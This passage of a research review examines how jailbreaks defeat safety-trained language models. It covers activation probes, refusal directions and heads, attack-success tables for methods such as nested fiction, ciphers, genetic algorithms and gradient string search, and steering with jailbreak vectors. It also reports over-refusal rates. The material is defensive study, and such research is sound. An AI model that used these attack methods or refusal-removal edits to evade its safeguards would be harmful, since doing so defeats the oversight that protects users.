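Jain and colleagues designed three jailbreaks for this language. One pairs an unsafe task with a safe one, and another mixes text from the two parts of the grammar. The third uses a task symbol that means the same as a familiar one but was left out of safety training, like a request translated into another language. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that matched the answer the model should have withheld.

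| Safety training | Learning rate | Plain unsafe input | Safe and unsafe task | Mixed text | Unfamiliar task symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Higher | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Supervised | Lower | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | Higher | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| DPO | Lower | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Unlearning | Higher | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Unlearning | Lower | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |

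On plain unsafe inputs, every model also scored at least 99.6% for giving the null symbol. The two scores total more than 100%, so they cannot describe the same outputs. The attack figures are better compared with the "plain unsafe input" column than read as ordinary attack success rates.

Successful attacks had activations much closer to those of safe inputs than plain unsafe inputs did, and $\Delta W$ barely affected them. Mixed text and unfamiliar task symbols, the most effective jailbreaks, had the activations closest to those of safe inputs. The researchers also appended one to ten artificial vectors to the input and optimised them by gradient descent. The more vectors they added, the closer the activations came to those of safe inputs. They excluded failed attempts from this analysis, but the steady trend across attack strengths partly makes up for that.

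The experiment is less useful for deciding whether attacks succeed through competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. Jain and colleagues based the two mixed attacks on competing objectives and the unfamiliar-symbol attack on mismatched generalisation. All three produced activations resembling those of safe inputs. However, safety training never included mixtures of safe and unsafe tasks, or of the two kinds of text, so the mixed attacks were also outside its coverage. Mismatched generalisation could therefore explain all three results.

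Safety training also made the model's top output score less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to changes in safe ones. Jain and colleagues argue that lower sensitivity makes attacks harder to construct, but it may only hinder the gradient search, as in Croce and Hein's tests. The attack with appended vectors took only ten gradient steps.

In a rough check using the table, greater separation between safe and unsafe inputs did not consistently predict resistance to jailbreaks. The model trained with DPO at the higher learning rate separated the inputs more than the one trained at the lower rate, and it was more resistant to the jailbreak that pairs a safe task with an unsafe one (31.5 against 56.1). But it was slightly less resistant to the other two jailbreaks, which were stronger attacks.

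Jain and colleagues also compared the distance between the average safe input and the average attacked input with how often the model followed the instruction. Safety-trained models tended to behave more safely when this distance was greater, but the model without safety training showed no such relation. Like the diverging point in image classifiers, the distance can't be measured without the attacked inputs, and they did not use it to predict results for a new model or a new attack.

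### Checks on Llama models

Jain and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on Meta's Llama models, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe requests built from word pairs such as "design" and "cycle" (safe) or "hijack" and "airplanes" (unsafe). Safe and unsafe requests formed separate groups in the chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion), but not in Llama 2 before fine-tuning. In Llama 2, fine-tuning also changed the activations of unsafe requests more than those of safe ones, and most of the weight change lay outside the output directions of the original weight matrix. Moving the weights gradually from the original model to the chat model increased the separation, as in the synthetic experiment.

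These checks lack the control that makes the synthetic results convincing. Meta had not released a version of Llama 2 with instruction training alone, so $\Delta W$ combines the effects of learning to follow instructions and learning to refuse. The checks also used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so they don't test the main claim, that jailbreaks work by resembling safe inputs. The evidence for that claim comes from the three-million-weight model and, independently, from Ball and colleagues' finding that effective jailbreaks make prompts look less harmful in a model's activations.

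### Three training objectives on real language models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, applied a similar design to models of realistic size. They started with three models that had no safety training (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) and fine-tuned all the weights of each in three ways, producing nine models. Supervised fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning used the same prompts but added GPT-4o's explanation of why each request was safe or harmful. The third method, ORPO, combines supervised learning with a term that makes the preferred response more likely than a rejected one.

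The data were not fully matched across methods. ORPO requires a rejected response for every prompt, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it from BeaverTails. The comparison between the two supervised methods is better controlled, although the added explanations are extra data.

To find where each model computed its refusals, they used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful request, replaced the activations of one component with those from a harmless request, and measured the effect on $L$, the gap between the scores of the likeliest refusal word and the likeliest compliance word:

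$$\text{effect} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

If $L$ is 4 for the harmful request, −4 for the harmless one and 0 after the replacement, the effect is 0.5. A value of 1 means the replacement removed the whole tendency to refuse, and a negative value means the component had been reducing that tendency. They tested MLPs as well as attention heads, which carry information from one token to another.

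In Llama, the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning came from an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal (−0.33). After reasoning-augmented training, it came from the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal (0.90). After ORPO, the effects were spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal evenly over many components, with effects between 0.24 and 0.47, while reasoning-augmented training left a few MLPs with strong, opposing effects. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after all three methods.

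In all three models, the refusal directions after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning-augmented training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem conclude that training on explanations creates a distinct kind of refusal, but part of the difference may come from the output format. The reasoning-augmented Gemma and Qwen models begin every reply with a reasoning passage, so the activations just before the reply may have less to do with refusing than in a model that refuses at once.

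They then used an automatic judge to measure attack success on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, and measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal | Gemma: attack success | Gemma: over-refusal | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 6.0 | 59.1 | 0.4 | 51.2 | 17.2 |
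| Supervised | 47.8 | 59.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 62.4 |
| Reasoning-augmented | 45.3 | 42.8 | 38.6 | 0.8 | 36.6 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 | 34.4 | 3.4 | 31.6 | 18.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success in every model, and reasoning-augmented training always caused less over-refusal than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The internal differences did not correspond to these results. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced the most similar refusal directions, but their attack success rates differed by 16 to 41 points. Reasoning-augmented training produced the most distinctive direction, but its attack success rate was within 6 points of supervised fine-tuning's in each model. The mismatch was clearest in Gemma, where supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal evenly over the model's components, but jailbreaks succeeded 44.2% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 3.4% after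 ORPO.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem suggest that attention heads are sensitive to wording, so a model whose refusals depend on them is easier to fool with role-play and similar framing. Llama fits this explanation after supervised fine-tuning, when role-play succeeded on 65% of requests. But such framing also succeeded roughly 50–60% of the time on Gemma after the same training, although no attention head dominated its refusals. Qwen, where MLPs dominated, resisted framing better but was more vulnerable to encoded requests. Those requests already succeeded more than 70% of the time before any safety training, so this weakness did not originate in how fine-tuning built refusal. The researchers tested each attack type on only 60 requests and call these results preliminary.

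They write that the internal structures predict vulnerabilities that standard behavioural tests cannot detect. But in the experiment they found the vulnerabilities with behavioural tests and then related them to the internal structures. To make a prediction, they would have had to state which attacks would work on a tenth model before running them.

The measurements also vary. In two runs under matched conditions, the same Gemma model refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one run and complied with them in the other. The published confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not any change that repeating the training might cause.

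### Separation in a model trained to reason

A smaller experiment also links wider separation to greater robustness, as Jain and colleagues did. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in four ways, with the same prompts and matched computing time. Two versions learned from fixed examples of reasoning, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by DPO. The other two used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own responses and is rewarded for good ones. One of these reasoned before answering and the other did not. Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance between resisting four attacks and answering harmless requests.

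To explain this, Kim and colleagues compared final-layer activations for attacked prompts and for harmless prompts that look suspicious. They compressed the activations to two dimensions with UMAP and measured the widest gap a boundary could leave between the two groups. This gap was largest in the most robust model. But distances on a UMAP projection are weak evidence about the original activations, and the comparison covers only four models.

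The ranking of the other models also depended on the attack. The model trained by supervised fine-tuning with reasoning resisted a gradient-guided string search better than the one trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning, but it did worse when a second language model repeatedly reworded the request. A single measure of separation could not have predicted both rankings. The rankings differed partly because the evaluation scored only the final answer. The string search sometimes made a reasoning model write a harmful answer in place of its reasoning and then a safe final answer. These responses counted as safe, which gave reasoning models an advantage under this attack.

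Adversarial training can also concentrate a model's representation of refusal in fewer directions in its activations. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared Llama 2's chat model with versions trained further while an adversary disturbed either the input embeddings or the activations inside the network. They expected disturbing the activations to spread the difference between harmful and harmless requests over more of these directions, but two directions accounted for about 74% of it, compared with 54% in the original chat model. The attacks they tested edited the model's activations directly, so the study does not show whether this concentration makes the model more or less resistant to jailbreak prompts.

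### What matched training leaves uncontrolled

We can attribute a reliable difference between two models to their training objective only if their training was otherwise the same. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a refusal direction from the original Llama-3.1-8B worked well in a supervised version but poorly in the fully trained Instruct model. The paper suggests that DPO may have weakened the Instruct model's tendency to refuse, but testing this would require comparing two models that differ only in the DPO step.

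In practice, it is difficult to change the objective without changing the data. Preference methods such as DPO and ORPO need examples of bad responses, which supervised fine-tuning does not use. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on the same tasks but gave the preference methods unsafe responses to reject. An advantage for ORPO could therefore come from its formula or from these extra examples.

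The effect of a training objective also depends on how long training lasts. Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on ordinary tasks, which can itself weaken safety. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, attack success was similar for all six objectives after 25,000–50,000 tokens of training. By 200,000–400,000 tokens, the models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO were the most vulnerable and those trained with ORPO the least. On the other three datasets, average attack success over all training lengths differed by at most 1.6 points between objectives, less than the margins of error. The researchers did not examine activations, so the study does not show what changed inside the models.

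DPO has done better when used to teach safety. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared DPO with several methods that steer a model's activations, using the same supervision for all of them, and both jailbreaks tested succeeded least often against DPO. It is therefore hard to judge robustness from the training objective without also knowing the data and the purpose of the training.

The same fine-tuning recipe can affect two models differently if they differ in ways that earlier tests miss. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared a model that finished pre-training on web text with one that finished on safety-related text. The two behaved very similarly after supervised fine-tuning. The same DPO training on general human preferences then lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests without jailbreaks by 9.1 percentage points in the web-text model and 6.8 points in the other,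 averaged over three runs. At a lower learning rate, the two models ended up close together.

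## Activations observed during successful and failed jailbreaks

Jain and colleagues' experiments with an invented language suggested that a jailbreak works by making an unsafe request resemble a safe one inside the model. Activations recorded from released chat models support this for some attacks but not for others. Classifiers trained on activations can distinguish jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, sometimes from the first layer. Distinguishing successful jailbreaks from failed ones is harder. In the most direct test, accuracy ranged from 70% to a little over 80% for familiar attack methods, but was often worse than guessing for new ones.

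### A probe for perceived harm

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) has the most detailed recordings. *JailbreakLens* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version with the same method and four of the same five models, so the two count as one study. Some attack success rates changed between versions. For example, the rate for a gradient-guided string search on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model rose from 4% to 24%.

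The five models are three Llama chat models and two sizes of Vicuna 1.5, another developer's instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. To measure how harmful a prompt appears in a model's activations, He and colleagues took 200 harmful requests and had GPT-4 write a harmless counterpart to each, such as "how to protect personal information" for "how to steal personal information". They trained probes on each layer's activations at the last prompt token, using 70% of the pairs, and tested them on the rest. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy approached 99% from around the tenth layer. The pairing controls for topic better than most datasets, although a probe could still rely on individual words such as "steal".

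They then applied the probes to seven kinds of jailbreak and treated the predicted probability of "safe" as a measure of how well the attack disguised the request. Most jailbreaks looked safe in roughly the first ten layers, but this is weak evidence of disguise because the probes are less accurate there. In Llama 2 7B, requests hidden in nested fiction or in a routine task still looked safe at the last layer. Prompts reworded by a second language model or evolved by a genetic algorithm looked harmful by then, yet these attacks succeeded 30% and 23% of the time, respectively, so a jailbreak can succeed without disguising the request.

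He et al. compared jailbreaks with plain safe and plain harmful prompts. They did not compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones, although 59–77% of attempts on Llama 2 7B failed, depending on the attack. The probes' training data contained no jailbreaks, so every attack family was new to them. However, He et al. did not test probes trained on one model on another model.

### Heads that favour refusal or compliance

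To find the components behind these differences, He and colleagues converted the probes' direction into words. In Llama 2 7B, one end corresponded to "Sure" and the other to "Sorry". They then gave each attention head and MLP a refusal score,

$$r_c(x) = F_c(x)^\top u_{\text{Sorry}} - F_c(x)^\top u_{\text{Sure}},$$

where $F_c(x)$ is the component's output for prompt $x$, and the vectors $u$ convert that output into its contribution to each word's score. A head that adds 3 to the score for "Sorry" and 1 to the score for "Sure" has a refusal score of 2.

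Two attention heads stood out, one in layer 21 that favoured refusal and one in layer 26 that favoured compliance. The table gives their activity in Llama 2 7B, scaled to equal 1 on plain harmful requests for the refusal head and on plain safe requests for the compliance head.

| Prompt | Compliance head | Refusal head | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 | – |
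| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 | 36% |
| Rewritten inside a routine task | 1.00 | 0.38 | 41% |
| Encoded as a programming problem | 1.00 | 0.48 | 37% |
| Reworded by a second model | 0.98 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Gradient-guided string search | 0.98 | 1.00 | 24% |
| Mutated templates | 0.07 | 0.28 | 26% |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.02 | 0.76 | 23% |

In the figures from He et al., two jailbreaks leave the refusal head fully active, and two others barely activate the compliance head. These results are less uniform than the paper's conclusion that every jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal and strengthens the compliance signal.

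In this model, the attacks that shifted the heads most also tended to succeed most often. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between attack success and the compliance head's value minus the refusal head's is 0.79. It is 0.54 for Llama 2 13B and 0.46 for Llama 3 8B, but −0.68 for Vicuna 7B and −0.40 for Vicuna 13B. Seven attacks per model are too few for precise estimates, but the measure is a poor basis for forecasting which attacks will work on a new fine-tuned model, because its relation to success may reverse from one model to another.

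He et al. report a different correlation, of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models, between the probe's "safe" probability and the shift in the heads. Their method produces part of this agreement, because they took the two target words from the probe's direction and then chose the heads by their effect on those words. Both measures are also internal to the model, so the correlation doesn't show whether either is related to jailbreak success.

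### Changes as the model answers

These measurements describe the model just before it replies, but He and colleagues also tracked the probe and the two heads token by token through the response. In a nested-fiction example, the refusal head showed little activity throughout, and the measurements resembled those for a safe request. In an example evolved by a genetic algorithm, the refusal head was strongly active at first and the model began by refusing. The head's activity then faded, and the model answered the request.

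Across many prompts, the probe scored those the model refused before answering as less safe than those it answered directly, even when the shift in the heads was the same. Both groups ended in harmful answers, so this comparison distinguishes two kinds of successful jailbreak rather than success from failure. A prediction based on the end of the prompt could classify a jailbreak as a failure because the model is about to refuse, and miss the harmful answer that follows.

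*Before the Last Token* (2026) found that probes on the final token missed some jailbreaks that were detectable from the activations of earlier tokens.

### The effect of model size and fine-tuning

Model size made little difference to attack success in He and colleagues' study. Averaged over the seven attacks, the success rate was 31% for Llama 2 7B and 34% for Llama 2 13B, and 56% and 51% for the corresponding Vicuna models. The probe readings also followed similar patterns at both sizes. Two pairs of models are only limited evidence that size alone offers little protection.

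The refusal and compliance heads were in the same places in Llama 2 and Vicuna models of the same size. He et al. infer that instruction tuning has little effect on the core refusal mechanism. However, the two chat models share a pre-trained base, which may have determined where these heads developed. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem fine-tuned the same base models in three ways and found that the most influential components changed with the training method.

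The two models differed in vulnerability despite the similar locations of their heads, with average attack success rates of 31% and 56%. The heads may work differently even where their positions match. On plain safe requests, the refusal head's value was −0.08 in Llama 2 7B but 0.43 in Vicuna 7B, so Vicuna's head was less selective. Llama 2's system prompt also included an instruction to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna's did not, so the difference in attack success does not come from training alone.

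### Jailbreak prompts in models without safety training

Models that have never learned to refuse also represent jailbreak prompts differently from ordinary ones. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) examined three base models, three instruction-tuned models, a Llama model whose safety training had been removed, and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

For each layer, they stacked the activations into a three-dimensional array, or tensor, with one axis for prompts, one for token positions and one for the numbers that the layer produces. They then approximated the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

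$$X_{ntj} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{jr}.$$

Here $a_{nr}$ is the strength of pattern $r$ in prompt $n$, while $b_{tr}$ and $c_{jr}$ describe how the pattern varies over token positions and over the layer's outputs. This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers. Kadali and Papalexakis trained a small classifier on these numbers, and it separated jailbreak prompts from benign ones well in all eight models, even in early layers.

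The result for base models helps to interpret the others, because a base model has no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat. In base models, the classifier must therefore be detecting a difference between the prompts themselves, not a failure of refusal. One possible difference is length, because the array includes token position and collections of real jailbreaks contain many long prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis do not claim that the layers with the best separation cause jailbreaks.

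They tested whether disrupting those layers stops harmful answers. On the Llama model without safety training, they bypassed any layer where the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 22 still produced harmful answers, compared with 39 when they bypassed only the attention outputs. The model still responded properly to 94 of 100 benign prompts when they bypassed whole layers, and to 92 when they bypassed only the attention outputs. Most of the 22 jailbreak prompts that still worked used personas or role-play, with instructions repeated throughout the prompt.

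These figures are weak evidence of how jailbreaks overcome refusal, because this model had no working safety training. Kadali and Papalexakis also counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent output as a blocked attack, though bypassing layers can easily cause such output. They report neither a baseline with every layer active nor a control with randomly chosen layers.

Kadali and Papalexakis also compared jailbreak prompts with benign prompts. Their training and test jailbreaks came from the same collection, and neither set included attacks found by automated optimisation, so the study did not test unseen attack families. They did transfer the patterns between fine-tuned models, learning them on the instruction-tuned Llama and applying them to the version without safety training. The transferred patterns helped to disrupt attacks, but Kadali and Papalexakis did not use them to predict which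 attacks would succeed.

### Entropy along the prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a signal that requires no trained classifier. At each token of a prompt, they converted an intermediate layer's activations into probabilities $p_t(v)$ for the next token $v$ and calculated the entropy,

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

which is high when the probability is spread over many possible tokens. Their best measure for two of the three models was the share of steps at which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If the typical direction is down and the entropies are 4, 3, 3.5, 2 and 1, three of the four steps go down and the score is 0.75. The typical direction was down for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but up for Gemma 7B, so the researchers had to determine it for each model from separate data.

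The reported results are AUROC values, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5. At a layer about 69% of the way through each network, the average AUROC over six pairs of datasets was 0.941 for both Llama and Qwen, and 0.759 for Gemma.

Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the benign prompts with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. AUROC fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436, which means the measure tended to rank the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. They conclude that the measure captures how a prompt is composed, not whether its meaning is harmful. They leave a comparison with simple measures of length, vocabulary and topic to future work, so any of these might explain the original result.

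Despite the paper's title, its harmful datasets consist of harmful requests without a jailbreak attached, so the paper tested neither familiar nor unseen attack families. Nikolenko and colleagues explicitly exclude predicting jailbreak success. The Llama and Gemma models were base models, so the paper does not show how safety fine-tuning would change the signal.

### Detection from the first layer

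*GUARD-SLM*, a defence for small language models, shows most clearly that detecting an attack differs from predicting its success. Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) trained its classifier on last-token activations from 94,320 prompts: 52,000 benign prompts, 32,490 plain harmful requests and 9,830 jailbreaks from nine attack families. They tested it on requests it had not seen, taken from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, but used the same nine attack families.

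The table compares how often each attack succeeded against the undefended Llama 2 7B chat model with how often the classifier flagged it from the first layer's output.

| Attack family | Attack success | Flagged at first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Cipher | 78.3% | 100.0% |
| Encoded as a programming problem | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| Branching search by a second model | 58.5% | 100.0% |
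| Nested fiction | 46.5% | 100.0% |
| Mixed hand-written techniques | 21.6% | 86.4% |
| Repeated rewording by a second model | 18.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 1.0% | 100.0% |
| Gradient-guided string search | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The classifier flagged every prompt from both the attack that always succeeded and the one that never did, so its output contains almost no information about which attacks will work on this model. The same string search also had a success rate of 0% on Vicuna and 0.5% on Mistral, and the classifier flagged all of those prompts at the first layer too.

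The detector was much worse at flagging harmful requests without a jailbreak. For Llama 2, it flagged only 53% of them at the first layer, rising to 99.5% from layer 16 onwards. The jailbreak signal in early layers must therefore come largely from the format that an attack adds to the request. Mia and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that jailbreak behaviour is visible in every layer, but the attack's unusual text would be visible there whether or not the model complied.

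The method doesn't need to predict attack success to work as a defence. It reduced attack success on Llama 2 to 0% for eight attack families and 0.74% for the ninth. But the layer-by-layer results cover only harmful prompts, so they do not show how often the method would block harmless ones. Mia and colleagues also did not test it on an unseen attack family or transfer a classifier to another fine-tuned model.

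### Length, wording and source as confounds

Controlled tests confirm that activation probes often rely on features simpler than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from benign prompts in instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But one probe for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on harmful requests from HarmBench, classifying most of them as benign. A basic classifier using only counts of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% on the original datasets, so high accuracy there required little understanding of meaning.

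Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, changing "bomb" to "bread", for example. With one set of prompts, the Llama probe still classified 79% of the harmless versions as harmful. This fell to 4% after GPT-4o reworded them. Harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process, caused false alarms 40–80% of the time.

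Safety probe scores can also vary with the source of a prompt. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two safety probes on two collections of harmless prompts. An early-layer probe separated the two collections better (AUROC 0.866) than it separated harmful from benign prompts from the same benchmark (0.643). A middle-layer probe separated harmful from benign prompts well (0.933), but it also distinguished the two harmless collections (0.792).

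One remedy is to compare each attack with a nearly identical harmless prompt. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) does this for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. In Qwen3.5-9B, a standard probe distinguished attacks from their harmless counterparts with an AUROC of 0.80. The paper's own probe reached 0.98 on applications represented in its training data but 0.84 on new ones.

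Even detection is unsolved in harder settings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested probes and language-model classifiers on requests for help with cyberattacks. None came close to perfect detection, and adversarial prompts evaded every method more than 1% of the time.

### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts on each of five chat models. An automatic judge labelled each response, and the researchers trained probes to predict that label from the activations at the end of the prompt. They balanced the data equally between successful and failed attempts, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

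When the training and test sets contained the same attack methods, probes that averaged activations over all layers were more than 80% accurate for two Llama models and a Mistral model, and at least 70% accurate for Qwen and Gemma. So even before the model writes anything, its activations contain information about whether the attack will succeed. But a probe could get much of this accuracy by recognising the attack method. Suppose half the attempts use a method that works 90% of the time and half use one that works 10% of the time. A classifier that identifies the method and always predicts its usual result will be 90% accurate, even though it cannot tell which attempts by the same method will succeed. In Kirch and colleagues' data, the median method succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and the most successful on 40%, so a probe could have gained accuracy this way.

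To test the probes on unseen attacks, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful methods and left out one at a time during training. Average accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%, and often below 50%. Accuracy was consistently higher for Mistral, which they describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. This is consistent with the recordings by He and colleagues, in which attacks affected the refusal and compliance heads in different combinations. But we would also expect poor transfer if the probes had learned to recognise particular attack methods. Comparing successes with failures within each method, or altering the activations directly, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

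Kirch and colleagues' design cannot identify which model is more vulnerable. The median attack method succeeded 2% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B and 26% of the time on the Mistral model, but the researchers balanced the data so that the success rate was 50% for both. This removed the difference that a model-level forecast would need to predict. They also trained the probes on each model's own activations and attack results, so anyone using the method on a newly fine-tuned model would first have to attack it.

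## Experiments that alter activations to test why a jailbreak works

Recordings show how a model's activations differ when a jailbreak succeeds, but not which of the differences made it succeed. To find out, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether its answer changes. These experiments show that a few directions in the activations strongly control refusal, and that a correction derived from one kind of jailbreak often stops others. Researchers disagree about whether this means jailbreaks share a mechanism. The experiments start mostly from attacks that have already worked, which limits their use for forecasting.

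### Differences and causes

A jailbreak changes a prompt in several ways at once. It might make the prompt longer, turn it into a story and add instructions about style. Each change affects the activations, whether or not it helps the attack. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) took four successful attacks and, for each one, set to zero the three internal features that the attack activated most strongly. The model still gave harmful answers in all four cases.

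The simplest intervention, often called steering, adds a vector to a layer's output:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the direction under test and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. A negative $\alpha$ subtracts the direction. If $h = (2, 1)$, $v = (0, 3)$ and $\alpha = -0.5$, the next layer receives $(2, -0.5)$. The prompt and the weights stay the same, so any change in the answer must come from the edit.

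A large edit can break the model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem steered their fine-tuned models along the refusal direction and gave them a general knowledge test. At $\alpha = 10$, the accuracy of the Llama model with supervised fine-tuning fell from 35.5% to zero, while the Gemma models' accuracy stayed fairly stable. Activation patching reduces this risk because it replaces an activation with one that the model produced on another input, such as the same request without the jailbreak.

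Two controls make either test more informative. Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disruption alone, and testing the edit on harmless requests shows whether it makes the model refuse everything. Even with both controls, restoring refusal does not prove that the jailbreak had weakened what the experimenter strengthened, because the edit may compensate for a different change that the jailbreak caused.

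### One refusal direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that a single direction in chat models' activations controls much of their refusal behavior. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

Other directions also affect refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that barely influenced one another's activity. They found several that each affected refusal more than a random vector did, although the effect weakened as they added more directions.

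In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous, incomplete and impossible requests. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Typical values were 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect: the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of incomplete or unsupported requests, so those refusals must partly depend on something else.

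The number of directions needed also depends on why the model refuses. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested sets of one, two, three and five directions on a Llama and a Qwen model. One direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training. When the model refused harmless requests because the prompt told it to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably control the refusals.

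Wang, Miehling and colleagues also found that different extraction methods could produce distinct directions that controlled safety refusals to a similar degree. A successful intervention therefore shows that a direction can change refusal, but not that the model normally uses that direction or that it uses no others.

### Jailbreak vectors that work across attacks

Ball and colleagues provide the main evidence for a shared mechanism. Their study, first released in June 2024 and published in 2026, used seven chat models from 2023 and 2024. Four were easy to jailbreak: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The other three were Llama models with stronger safety training.

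They began with 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak. For each type $j$ that worked well enough, they ran 282 requests with and without the jailbreak, recorded a middle layer's activations at the end of the instruction and averaged the differences:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{282}\sum_{i=1}^{282}\big(h(\text{request}_i \text{ with jailbreak } j) - h(\text{request}_i)\big).$$

This average is the jailbreak vector. They then tested it on successful attacks they had not used to build it, normally 20 of each type, by subtracting the vector at every token while the model processed the prompt and wrote its answer. If two jailbreaks work differently, the vector from one should do little to stop the other.

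The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded, averaged over vectors and attack types. Without intervention the figure would be 100%, because the test included only attacks that had already succeeded. For the third column, the researchers removed the part of each vector associated with harmfulness, as explained below.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Harmfulness part removed | Random vector |
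|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

Subtracting a jailbreak vector stopped nearly all attacks in most models. Random vectors stopped some too, sometimes because the answer no longer addressed the question. The averages include attacks of the same type as the vector, but in the four easily jailbroken models these were less than a tenth of the total, too few to explain the result. The vector from a gradient-guided string search reduced the success rate of all attacks to 0% in Qwen and both Vicuna models. The least effective vectors left 13–14% of attacks working in the Vicuna models.

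The Llama models provide less evidence because only two or three types of jailbreak worked on each of them, which left 37 to 50 successful attacks to test.

The vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66 in the four easily jailbroken models. They were less similar to a vector for happiness and to one for translation into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak. In Qwen, vectors from early and late layers stopped far fewer attacks than those from middle layers.

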